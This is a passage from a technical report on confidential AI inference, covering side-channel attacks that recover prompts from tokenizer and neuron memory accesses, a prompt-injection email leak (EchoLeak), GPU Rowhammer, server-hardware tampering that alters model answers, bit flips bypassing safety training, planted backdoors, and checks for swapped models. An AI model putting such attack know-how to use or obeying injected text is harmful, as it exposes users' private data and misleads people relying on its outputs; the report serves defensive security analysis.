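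The problem grows when an AI agent has many tools. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) places the agent's model, local memory and passwords inside a TEE, but finds that the TEE covers outside storage and online services only partly or not at all. The paper cites EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in 2025 that let a single malicious email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Running Copilot in a TEE would not have prevented this, because the attack worked through the email's text, not through the host.

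Software in the TEE can still enforce rules on what data leaves it. It could compare every outgoing request with a list of permitted destinations, or ask the user to approve each one. Shiina and colleagues designed a ledger that records such requests, so a user can find a leak later. But a list wouldn't stop an agent from sending too much data to a permitted search company, and people who have to approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them.

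If the tool is another company's agent, the clinic would have to trust that company's software as well. Suppose the summarizing agent passes the letter to a second agent that books appointments. The clinic has no connection to the second agent's machine, so the first agent has to check that machine's attestation for the clinic, under rules that are part of the first agent's measured software. Forough and colleagues list attestation across such chains as an open problem and report that no widely established framework covers an agent from end to end. For now, a clinic that needs premise 5 to hold literally would have to turn off every tool that runs outside the protected area.

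## What the operator can still infer from a protected machine

Even if the clinic's provider has turned off every outside tool and its measured software sends the letter nowhere, Premise 6 can still fail, because the operator controls the host and can watch how the protected machine behaves while it processes the letter. Message headers and transfer times on the way to the GPU reveal a little, as do the sizes of encrypted replies on the network. The host can also see which parts of memory the machine uses, and with an ordinary tokenizer that is enough to reconstruct most of a prompt.

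### Why encryption doesn't hide where a program looks

The host still manages a CVM's encrypted memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, to divide the server's memory among customers and sometimes to move a virtual machine to another server. Intel's TDX lets the host temporarily block a page for these tasks. When the CVM next needs that page, the processor pauses the CVM and reports to the host which page it needed. This doesn't reveal the page's contents, but the host can record the order in which the CVM uses its pages.

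The host can locate the CVM's memory accesses more precisely through the processor's caches, which the CVM shares with the host's programs and which hold data in 64-byte lines. The host can't read the CVM's lines, but some of its own operations take longer, or fail, if the CVM has just used a particular line. A page has 64 lines, so this method is 64 times more precise than watching pages.

Intel has made such spying harder. The host can't edit a CVM's page tables directly, and if it reads the CVM's memory it gets a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext. An update to TDX also blocked all the known versions of single-stepping, an attack in which the host interrupts the CVM after every instruction, but *TDXploit* (2025) describes a way to revive it with an accuracy above 99.99%. Single-stepping is slow enough to be noticeable, and the attacks described below don't need it.

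### Recovering a prompt from the tokenizer

The tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table to find their numbers. Suppose it knew only five words and kept each on its own line of memory.

| Line | Word | Token number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | asthma | 310 |
| 2 | eczema | 42 |
| 3 | has | 77 |
| 4 | son | 15 |
| 5 | your | 208 |

The tokenizer reads lines 5, 4, 3 and 1 to convert "your son has asthma", and lines 5, 4, 3 and 2 to convert "your son has eczema". All five lines are encrypted, but a host that sees which lines are read and knows which word is on each can reconstruct the sentence.

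*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied a real table, the one llama.cpp uses for Meta's Llama 3.2, which spreads 128,256 tokens over 2,175 pages. A host that sees only which page was read is left with about 59 candidate tokens for each lookup, while one that sees the cache line usually has one or a few. The tokenizer also looks up many fragments that it later joins into longer tokens, so the host's record contains much more than the prompt. The researchers gave this record to a small language model and asked it to pick out the original text.

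The underlying leaks were found on three generations of Intel server processors (Xeon Silver 4510, Xeon Gold 6526Y and Xeon 6736P). Prompt recovery was tested on the Xeon 6736P, in a TDX virtual machine with one processor core and 8 GB of memory. The attacker needs control of the host and the model's vocabulary, but not physical access or the model's weights.

The operator must first find where the table's entries are in memory, which the researchers did by sending their own prompts and watching the machine. This took about six hours and 4,000 prompts for Llama 3.2, and the result stays valid until the program restarts. An operator can easily send prompts to its own service, so this step is not much of an obstacle. The operator can then recover a customer's prompt by watching the machine process it once.

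The researchers tried 500 one-sentence questions and 500 invented customer profiles on two models with a billion parameters each. The similarity score falls with every character one would have to insert, delete or replace to restore the original.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of the recovered question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
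| Questions with a similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles with all credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the social security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Average time to tokenize a question while under observation | 62 ms | 346 ms |

Many of the errors were trivial, such as a slash in place of the full stop in "Ave.". A user would hardly notice the delay.

The test conditions were simpler than those of a commercial service. The prompts were short, and the machine had one core and handled one request at a time. A busy server tokenizes many customers' prompts on many cores, which could make it harder for the host to tell whose words it is seeing. The model also ran on the main processor without a GPU, but using a confidential GPU wouldn't prevent the attack, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor anyway. A secret vocabulary would stop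 the attack in its present form, but companies that adapt a public model usually keep its vocabulary.

All the clinic's attestation checks would pass during this attack, because the operator changes nothing in the measured software. Unlike the TEE.fail attack, this one doesn't require opening the server.

### Recovering tokens from the neurons that a server skips

Some servers leak prompts because of a trick that makes them faster. After the attention step in each layer of a language model, the data passes through thousands of neurons, small calculations each with its own weights. In some models, most neurons output zero for any given token, so the server can skip part of their weights without changing the reply. This can double the speed. But different tokens activate different neurons, so the parts of memory the server reads depend on the prompt.

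Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) showed in *SparSEEty* that a host can infer the text from these reads. The weights that a server skips for one neuron take up 6 or 8 kB, more than a page, so the host only has to watch page accesses and know which pages belong to which neuron. The CVM loads the model from a disk that the host provides, so the host sees which part of the file the CVM is reading. The CVM must also ask the host for new pages to hold the data. The researchers located each neuron's weights by combining the disk reads, page requests and page accesses.

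For each token, the host then learns which neurons were active, but not how strongly. As in Luo and colleagues' attack on stolen KV caches, an attacker with a copy of the model rebuilds the text token by token. Here the attacker tries possible next tokens, starting with the most likely given the text recovered so far, and keeps the first one that would activate the same neurons.

Watching every neuron in the first layer slowed the service by 33% to 114%, which an operator's customers might notice, so the researchers watched only the 100 most informative neurons. This reduced the slowdown to between 3.7% and 7.2%. In principle, 15 neurons could distinguish 32,000 tokens (2^15 = 32,768), but only if each were active half the time and independently of the others. The prompts and replies recovered with 100 neurons scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which 1 is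 a perfect copy. This held for all five models tested, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all five sets of prompts, one of them medical.

When the researchers watched only 30 or 40 neurons, the method reconstructed "19 April 1984" as "19 April 2001" and "November" as "September". It picks the most likely token that fits, so its mistakes look natural, and someone reading the clinic's stolen letter could not tell that a date was wrong.

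This attack applies to far fewer services than the tokenizer attack. Jo and colleagues attacked PowerInfer, a program that skips inactive neurons, running on the main processor of a TDX machine that served a single user. Two of the five models naturally have too few inactive neurons, so the researchers set the smaller half of their neurons' outputs to zero. The attacker also needs the weights of the model, or of the public model it is based on, but doesn't need to send any prompts.

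Private fine-tuning gave little protection. The researchers added weights that the attacker didn't know, and the attack still scored at least 0.98 on four of the five models when it watched 200 neurons. On the fifth, OPT-6.7b, it reached 0.91 with 400 neurons. Moving work to the GPU protected some models but not others. With only the least active half of the neurons left on the main processor, the attack still scored a perfect 1 on three models but fell to 0.03 on OPT-6.7b. A service that runs every neuron on a confidential GPU would avoid this leak. The clinic's provider might be exposed if it keeps part of the model in main memory to save on GPUs.

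### Hiding the lookups

The most obvious defence is to read the whole table for every lookup. With a five-word table, the tokenizer would read all five lines each time and keep the one it needed, so the host would see the same accesses whatever the text. This is a form of constant-time code, in which neither the running time nor the memory accesses depend on secret data. Cryptographers use it routinely, but their tables are small. The table in llama.cpp takes up about 9 MB. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15.5 lookups per token for a Llama model, so the clinic's 2,000-token letter would need roughly 31,000 lookups. Reading the full table each time would move about 280 GB of data for a 9 kB letter.

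Oblivious RAM (ORAM) achieves the same effect with fewer reads. A simple version stores the table in a secret random order, along with some dummy lines. The first time the tokenizer needs "asthma", it reads the line containing that word and copies it to a small store called the stash. If "asthma" comes up again, the tokenizer takes it from the stash and reads an unused dummy line as a decoy. It scans the entire stash on every lookup, so the host can't see which entry it used. The host sees only reads of random lines, with no repeats. After a fixed number of lookups, the program must reshuffle the table, which is slow.

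Researchers disagree about whether ORAM is fast enough. Hornetz and colleagues found that it made a lookup 53 to 369 times slower, but called the overhead acceptable because a lookup still took only microseconds, much less time than the model's own calculations. Lee and colleagues call the same kind of defence impractical. In their test, it made the whole tokenizer 19.3 times slower and the wait for the first token of the reply 3.1 times longer on average. Their result is a better guide to the delay the clinic would notice, because they timed a complete service, while Hornetz and colleagues timed separate lookups on a desktop processor.

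Lee and colleagues' own design, OTRO, relies on the tokenizer's tables never changing while the service runs. It keeps several copies of the table, each in its own random order, and reshuffles a used copy in the background while the others handle lookups. With a Llama model it keeps 29 copies that each serve 16,000 lookups, so the clinic's letter would use up about two. The GPU also starts on the first part of the prompt while the main processor is still tokenizing the rest, which offsets much of the remaining delay.

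On a TDX machine with an H100 GPU, OTRO made the wait for the first token 1.8 to 2.1 times longer for prompts of 2,000 words, on the three models it suits best. The clinic's 1,500-word letter would also be in the range where the relative slowdown is large, but the wait at that length is only about a quarter of a second, so a doctor would barely notice the difference. At 100,000 words, OTRO was 2% to 4% faster than the unprotected service. This comparison somewhat overstates OTRO's advantage, because the unprotected service waited for the whole prompt before starting the GPU and would presumably also have gained from overlapping the work.

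The fourth model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, still took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on long prompts, because it is so small that the GPU finishes before the reshuffling does. The copies need 1.2 to 2.4 GB of main memory, a small amount for a server with hundreds of gigabytes.

OTRO doesn't hide the length of a prompt. Lee and colleagues estimated how much this would help an operator identify which of 20,000 known chatbot prompts a customer had sent. The length alone narrowed the list to the equivalent of about 46 candidates. Knowing the number of lookups as well cut this to about three, so OTRO makes dummy lookups, which bring it back to 46. For prompts over 500 bytes, the length alone left about two candidates. The operator couldn't learn the words of a new letter this way, because it is on nobody's list, but could confirm that the clinic had sent a particular known document.

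Padding reduces this leak. If the clinic's computer padded every letter to 16 kB before encrypting it, all letters up to that size would have the same length in transit. The server would then have to ignore the padding but still take as long on short letters as on long ones, since the running time would otherwise reveal the length. Lee and colleagues don't try to hide running time, and their security proof covers only an attacker who watches memory accesses.

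### Tokenizing on the clinic's own computer

The clinic's computer could convert the letter into token numbers itself, encrypt them and send them. The protected machine would only have to pass the numbers on to the GPU, and it can copy 2,000 numbers in the same way whatever their values. The reply could also come back as numbers for the clinic's computer to turn into text. The vocabulary is small enough to include in an app.

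This works best when the whole model runs on a confidential GPU. A model on the main processor starts by fetching a row of values for each token from a table in main memory, and Jo and colleagues cite an earlier attack that recovers tokens from those fetches. A safety filter inside the TEE may also need the letter as text or use a different vocabulary, and would then have to tokenize the letter again, with the same leak as before. The server would also have to check the numbers it receives, because a malicious customer could insert tokens with special meanings, such as those that mark the operator's instructions. Neither Hornetz and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested this approach.

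### Who has to prevent these leaks

Intel excludes leaks through shared hardware, such as caches, from the protections it promises for TDX. In an April 2026 announcement, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says developers can mitigate the attack in software inside the TEE by following its advice on side channels. AMD similarly excludes leaks to a hypervisor that watches which pages a CVM uses. Both companies thus leave it to the developers of the tokenizer and other software in the CVM to reduce these leaks.

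OTRO supports Intel's claim about what software can do. But llama.cpp's developers wrote it to run models quickly on ordinary computers, whose owners have no reason to hide anything from their own machines. Every provider that runs such a program in a CVM must add protections that its developers may never have considered, and must do the same for each library that handles the customer's text.

Hornetz and colleagues also propose changes to the processor. The caches could keep the host's data separate from the CVM's even when both refer to the same physical address, and the processor could let a CVM that never has to move to another server prevent the host from blocking its pages. Current TDX processors offer neither option. They also suggest a monitor inside the CVM that would raise an alarm if the machine paused unusually often, but they didn't test one. The preparation for their attack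 made the service about ten times slower, so a monitor might catch it more easily than Jo and colleagues' slowdown of a few per cent.

A reviewer who can read the measured software can see whether its tokenizer hides the lookups. The clinic can't detect the attack, because it would see only a slightly slower reply. Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025, so the companies behind the large protected services already know about the problem. On the project's website, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) say that they tested only Intel's processors and that their methods rely on Intel's hardware. But researchers have used other methods to show cache attacks on AMD's SEV, so a provider that uses AMD can't assume its tokenizer is safe.

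### Parts of inference that remain untested

Turning the reply's token numbers back into text also involves table lookups. Hornetz and colleagues expect this step to leak from a TDX machine in much the same way, but they didn't test it. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes a working attack on this step by another program on the same computer, for models that people run on their own laptops and desktops. OTRO protects the conversion between text and token numbers in both directions, and it added almost no delay between the words of a reply in its developers' tests.

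There seems to be no published test of the other software that handles text in a CVM, such as the code that combines the letter with the operator's instructions, checks the reply for phrases that should end it, or extracts a search query for an outside tool. Any of these programs could access memory differently depending on the words it processes. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leaks during reply generation as an open problem for confidential AI agents.

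The largest gap in the published evidence concerns the GPU. The attacks on sparse attention and on mixtures of experts came from programs running on the same GPU, which wasn't in confidential mode. A host can't run such a program on a confidential GPU that it is locked out of, but it can still observe when data enters and leaves and how large the encrypted transfers are, and it can read the registers that NVIDIA leaves accessible. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to recover a prompt from these signals, so it is unclear how much they reveal.

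## Whether the promised model ran unaltered

The six premises all concern who could read the clinic's letter. Even if nobody else read it, the summary could be wrong because the server did not run the promised calculation. An error such as a wrong dose could hurt the patient more than a leak would.

The provider may run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. An intruder may alter the model's weights or its replies through a compromised part of the server. Errors in the GPU's memory, accidental or caused by an attacker, may also damage the weights.

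### Cheaper models under the same name

Storing weights with fewer bits saves a provider money. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits. On a GPU with 183 GB of usable memory, the 16-bit version leaves 43 GB for KV caches, enough for about 65 letters like the clinic's, while the 4-bit version leaves 148 GB, enough for about 225. This is honest if the provider discloses it, but a customer who paid for the full-precision model cannot tell from a single summary which version wrote it.

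*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting such swaps, lists other likely substitutes: an older release, a smaller model from the same family, or a model from another family. A provider can also save money by swapping models for only a small share of requests.

Some providers run the wrong calculation by mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of companies that host the Kimi K2 model, in which some matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on rough measures of tool use. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens. Some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

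### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. A program that opens one row thousands of times between refreshes can make the neighbouring rows leak faster, until some of their bits flip. This attack, known as Rowhammer, has worked on the main memory of ordinary computers for over a decade.

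*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate a Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. To prevent bit flips, the card's memory tracks up to 16 heavily used rows in each bank and refreshes their neighbours early. The researchers got around this by hammering at least 17 rows at once, and flipped 8 bits in the four banks they tested.

Flipping a single bit in a model's weights can destroy nearly all of its accuracy. A 16-bit weight has five exponent bits, which set its scale. Changing the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical small weight by 2^16 = 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip reduced the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to about 0.1%, roughly the same as guessing among their 1,000 categories. Flips in less important bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage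 points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, but 8 attempts were enough on average to destroy nearly all the accuracy.

The attacker had to run a program on the victim's GPU while the GPU's error correction was off. The victim also had to use a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, so that the attacker could free memory containing a weak bit just before the victim loaded its weights. The clinic would probably notice damage this severe. Subtler damage is also possible in principle. *PrisonBreak* (2025), an earlier paper, reports bypassing language models' safety training with at most 25 chosen bit flips.

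Three later attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. This let the attacker's program reach others' memory and eventually take control of the host. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then greatly increased the number of flips. Earlier attacks spent as much time on decoy rows, which divert the memory's defence, as on the rows next to the target. GPUThor opens the target's neighbours up to 6.6 times as often and opens only decoys when the defence is about to act.

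| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000, error correction off | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Destroyed the accuracy of image-recognition models |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashes and control of the host, even with error correction on |

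NVIDIA recommends error-correcting code (ECC) as a defence. On these cards, the GPU appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like one, so the GPU may "repair" the wrong bit and continue with bad data. ECC uses about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%.

ECC stopped the four earlier attacks. Under GPUThor's hammering, an A6000 with ECC on had about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each such error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, but the GPU keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds after detecting the error. The attacker needs less than one millisecond of that to take over the host, though this works only if the IOMMU is off. Lin and colleagues also found a triple flip that ECC silently miscorrected, and used it to take over the host with both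 ECC and the IOMMU on. Finding usable flips took about four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes.

So far the flips have appeared only on four workstation cards of one generation, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The 2025 tests found none on the A100 data-centre GPU or a laptop RTX 3080, and the 2026 tests found none on several others, including the A10, A30, L4 and L40. Neither set of tests included the H100 or B200. Those GPUs use a different type of memory with its own error correction, which should make the attack harder but not impossible. Confidential mode also gives the whole GPU to one CVM, so another customer can't place data next to the clinic's. The researchers expect this to block tampering between customers, but they didn't test it.

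A customer may have no control over ECC. The cloud provider that supplied three of the four vulnerable cards had it disabled and gave customers no way to enable it.

### Tampering through the server's management hardware

On 29 October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium published a demonstration, made in partnership with NVIDIA, of an attacker changing a model's answers by compromising the server it runs on. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that such a compromise is not visible to traditional security controls. Eclypsium sells a product that monitors AI servers (Eclypsium, *AI Infrastructure*), so it benefits if customers believe that their existing tools would miss the attack.

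Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report, describes an attack that starts on a network that can reach one of two small computers inside the server: the data processing unit (DPU), which helps run the data centre, or the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets staff manage the server remotely. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory, including the model's weights. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees nothing unusual. One altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. In another test, the model rated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as much more likely.

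Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that Eclypsium also warns that a subtle change could bias a model towards writing insecure code. Insecure code is harder to notice than a wrong answer about chest pain, because it may work normally until somebody attacks it.

Two independent hardware experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. One said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other attacks that use direct memory access, which fits NVIDIA's comment that the industry already knew about everything in the scenarios. NVIDIA also says that strong memory access protections block the attack, and Eclypsium agrees that it works only when some security settings are off. CNN doesn't name the model or say how often the attack succeeded. The demonstration is good evidence that an intruder can carry out the attack on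 a badly configured server, but it doesn't show how many servers are exposed.

A CVM should resist this attack because TDX and SEV-SNP stop devices from reading or changing its private memory. On an ordinary server, the clinic's protection depends on the operator's settings.

### Hashing the weights

The software in the CVM can hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to a register that the attestation report covers. The clinic then compares this hash with the one the model's developer published. If the provider has quantized the model or swapped it for another, the hashes won't match.

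The hash also detects changes too small for most tests of a model's behaviour to reveal. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu, in an experiment, planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. The article also quotes joint advice from Microsoft and NVIDIA to check a signature on the model file, because no amount of testing can establish what the file is, "only how it behaves".

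Like the other measurements in the report, the hash doesn't reflect changes made after loading, such as a flipped bit. The measured software must also use only the weights it hashed, since a server could otherwise load the promised model and send the letter to a cheaper one. And if the developer keeps the model secret, the clinic can confirm only that the hash matches the one the developer announced, not that the hashed file is the model the developer says it is.

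### Recomputing a sample of replies

A verifier with a copy of the model can run the clinic's letter through it again and compare the results. But even honest servers don't always reproduce their own replies. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. On a GPU, the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different replies.

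Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for this noise. For each position in the reply, a model gives every token a score, called a logit. The server adds random noise to the scores, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random number generator that starts from a number called a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can therefore reproduce the noise exactly and compute

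gap = highest total − total of the token that the provider chose.

Suppose the verifier gets totals of 12.31 for "asthma" and 12.30 for "wheezing", and the provider's summary says "wheezing". The gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider had chosen a token with a total of 9.00, the gap would be 3.31, which rounding would be unlikely to cause. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from machines that run the promised model unaltered.

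In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, fewer than the 400 in the clinic's summary, the method separated a 4-bit version of a model from the original with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a batch from the 4-bit model scored worse than a batch from the original in more than 999 of 1,000 comparisons. Small deviations were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different GPUs. For one model, differences between machines that both ran the model as promised partly hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

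*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that the provider and the verifier must also handle random numbers in the same way. Some programs skip the random draw when only one token remains after filtering, and if only one side does this, the two use different random numbers from then on. Their use of speculative decoding, a way of speeding up replies, must match as well. For openly published models, a verifier can do without an agreed seed by asking for the most likely token every time.

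Another approach is to remove the noise. *LLM-42* (2026) checks the tokens a server produces and redoes them when it finds a mismatch. *Vosti* (2026) goes further with a system designed and formally verified to give bit-for-bit identical scores for the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state. Its developers report speeds comparable to ordinary systems when most of the work is writing replies. A verifier with the same set-up could then require an exact match.

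Checking a reply is often 3 to 5 times as fast as generating it, because the verifier can process the finished reply in one pass instead of token by token. The verifier also needs to check only a sample. If a provider swapped the model for 1% of requests and every check of a swapped reply caught it, 300 random checks would expose the provider with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But the provider must not know in advance which replies the verifier will check.

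A provider could instead send compressed copies of the model's internal values, called fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues' version detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But fingerprints show only that the text is consistent with the model's calculations, so a provider could write any text, run it through the right model and send correct fingerprints.

### Comparing an API with a reference model

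A customer who sees only the replies can test them statistically. The simplest tests compare many replies from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model, and measure whether the two sets differ more than chance would allow. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found one such test weak. On smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider. It did better on larger models, but its detection rate there also fell to about 5% when the provider swapped the model for a random 20% of requests.

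*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes ranking each of the service's replies among replies to the same prompt from a local copy of the model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test typically uses 100 local replies per prompt. If the models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so too many replies near one end suggest a different model.

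Honest providers can fail these tests too, because they choose their own temperature, repetition penalties and system prompts, usually without documenting them. According to *API-TAIL*, an auditor who compares a service with a single reference set-up mistakes these choices for substitution. The paper's own test uses only the text of the replies and doesn't assume that the service applies the customer's settings, but the auditor still needs the weights of the promised model.

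### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince a customer that it ran a particular calculation without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights, much like a hash. With each reply, it sends a proof that applying those weights to the customer's prompt gave the stated result. The customer can check the proof without the model or a GPU.

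Proving time depends heavily on the method and hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one inference by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and that the customer needed 2.4 seconds to check the proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds per pass for the 13-billion-parameter version. At one pass per token, the clinic's 400-token summary would take 3.7 days to prove. A single proof over the finished text might avoid much of that time, since one pass gives the scores for every position.

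Newer figures are lower for some models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a company trained a model, reports 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, counting only the parts of a 512-token pass that its proof covers. The time grew only 8.3-fold when the model grew 104-fold. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can share the work. But *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds on 32 processor threads for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters. The largest model in these measurements has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models.

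*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a faster method. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, and the customer checks a sampled path through the network in 12 milliseconds. However, the proof is 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and the check could miss a small alteration outside the sampled path.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What the verifier must hold |
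|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights in an attestation report | Any change to the model file before loading | Changes in memory after loading; forged reports | The published hashes and the chip makers' certificates |
| Recomputing a sample | Different or quantized models, sampling errors and tampering that affect the sampled replies | Faults in other replies; changes as small as the rounding noise | The weights, a trusted program and a GPU; the prompt, reply and seed |
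| Statistical test | Large, frequent substitution | Occasional substitution; often quantization; a fault in one particular reply | Many replies and, usually, a copy of the model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Any departure from the calculation it covers | A bad model behind the commitment; steps outside the proof | The commitment and the proof |

### Correct replies from a server that leaks

An ordinary server that ran the promised model and logged every prompt would pass checks based on recomputation, statistical tests or zero-knowledge proofs, because copying a prompt doesn't change the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the customer from learning the model's weights, but the server can still read the prompt.

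Recomputation can reduce confidentiality, because the verifier needs the letter too. The clinic could avoid this by having the verifier check only made-up letters, but a provider that recognized them could run the promised model on those and a cheaper one on the rest. The made-up letters would have to look like the clinic's ordinary ones and arrive in the same way. Alternatively, the verifier could work on real letters inside its own CVM, but the clinic would then have to check the six premises for that CVM too.

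## What protection costs in speed and visibility

A provider that moves the clinic's model into a CVM with a confidential GPU gets fewer replies per hour from the same hardware. If throughput (tokens produced per second) falls by a fraction x, serving the same customers takes 1/(1 − x) times as many GPUs. A 3% loss requires about 3% more GPUs, and a 39% loss requires about 64% more.

Confidential mode slows the GPU's own calculations very little, because the GPU works on plaintext. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that NVIDIA's B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in this mode.

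The loss comes from moving data between the CVM and the GPU, which requires encryption and a pass through the staging buffer. These steps cut the speed of copying data to the B300 from 55 to 11 GB/s. At those speeds, moving the clinic's 655 MB KV cache back from main memory would take 58 milliseconds instead of 12. The letter is only 8,000 bytes of token numbers. Estimates of the fixed delay for such a small transfer range from 3–6 microseconds (Asad and Grunseid) to about 330 microseconds (Yin and Wang), both too short for a doctor to notice.

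### What one launch costs

Asad and Grunseid measured the cost of protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Their company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing services and so benefits from low figures, but their paired design rules out many errors. They ran each test with protection on and off, on the same machine with the same disks, model files and GPUs, changing only the GPU's confidential mode and TDX. They also restarted the machine between runs. An early run without these precautions showed a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state.

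For each token of a reply, the main processor launches many small pieces of work on the GPU. One launch took 3.45 microseconds with protection off and 15.7 with it on. Asad and Grunseid attribute the increase of about 12 microseconds to the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU. In a confidential machine with eight GPUs, the figure rose to about 31 microseconds per launch.

They then wrote a test program that imitates one step of writing a reply, with 181 launches. Protection should have added

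181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2,200 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds.

The step actually went from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, an increase of 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per launch, so the 12-microsecond figure is a minimum. Asad and Grunseid nevertheless say their rule exactly predicted the loss on a real server. In a test with vLLM, each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer, which matches about 185 launches at 12 microseconds each. The match may be partly luck, since the same rule underestimates the increase on their own test program by 1.5 milliseconds.

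Launching less often reduces the slowdown. A CUDA graph records a sequence of launches once and replays it with a single command. When the test program recorded the whole step as one graph, the step took 2,500 microseconds without protection and 2,589 with it, so the slowdown fell from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Real servers don't cut launches this far. vLLM breaks its graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 launches per step, and protection cut its throughput by a third in the test.

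Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to copies rather than launches. In their vLLM test, a B300 handled 128 requests at once, and each step took 30.2 milliseconds with protection and 21.5 without. A similar number of launches at 12 microseconds each would explain only about a quarter of that difference. They traced nearly all of it to a few small copies in each step. vLLM is written to run these copies alongside other work, but in confidential mode they run one at a time. The papers all attribute the slowdown to traffic between processor and GPU, but an operator who fixes only the launches could still be left with most of it.

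### Tuned and untuned servers

SGLang, another widely used program for serving models, normally prepares the next step while the last token is still being copied back to main memory. In confidential mode, this small copy blocks all other work, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34% to 39% with standard SGLang and an 8-billion-parameter model.

The delay would hardly affect the clinic. With 64 requests running at once, its 400-token summary would take 3.3 seconds to write instead of 2.2. The provider bears most of the burden. Energy per token rose by about 29% because the GPU produced far fewer tokens, even though it drew less power while waiting (543 watts instead of 687). Asad and Grunseid cite that lower power draw when they say that protection leaves energy use unaffected or even lowers it.

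A modified version of SGLang removed the delay by copying in the background. The time per token on one GPU fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. In a fuller test, the loss stayed within 1% at different loads. That test used a 72-billion-parameter model, whose steps take longer, so a fixed delay matters less. The result is therefore not evidence that the loss on the same workload fell from 39% to under 1%. When the paper came out in June 2026, this change was not yet standard in the programs most providers use.

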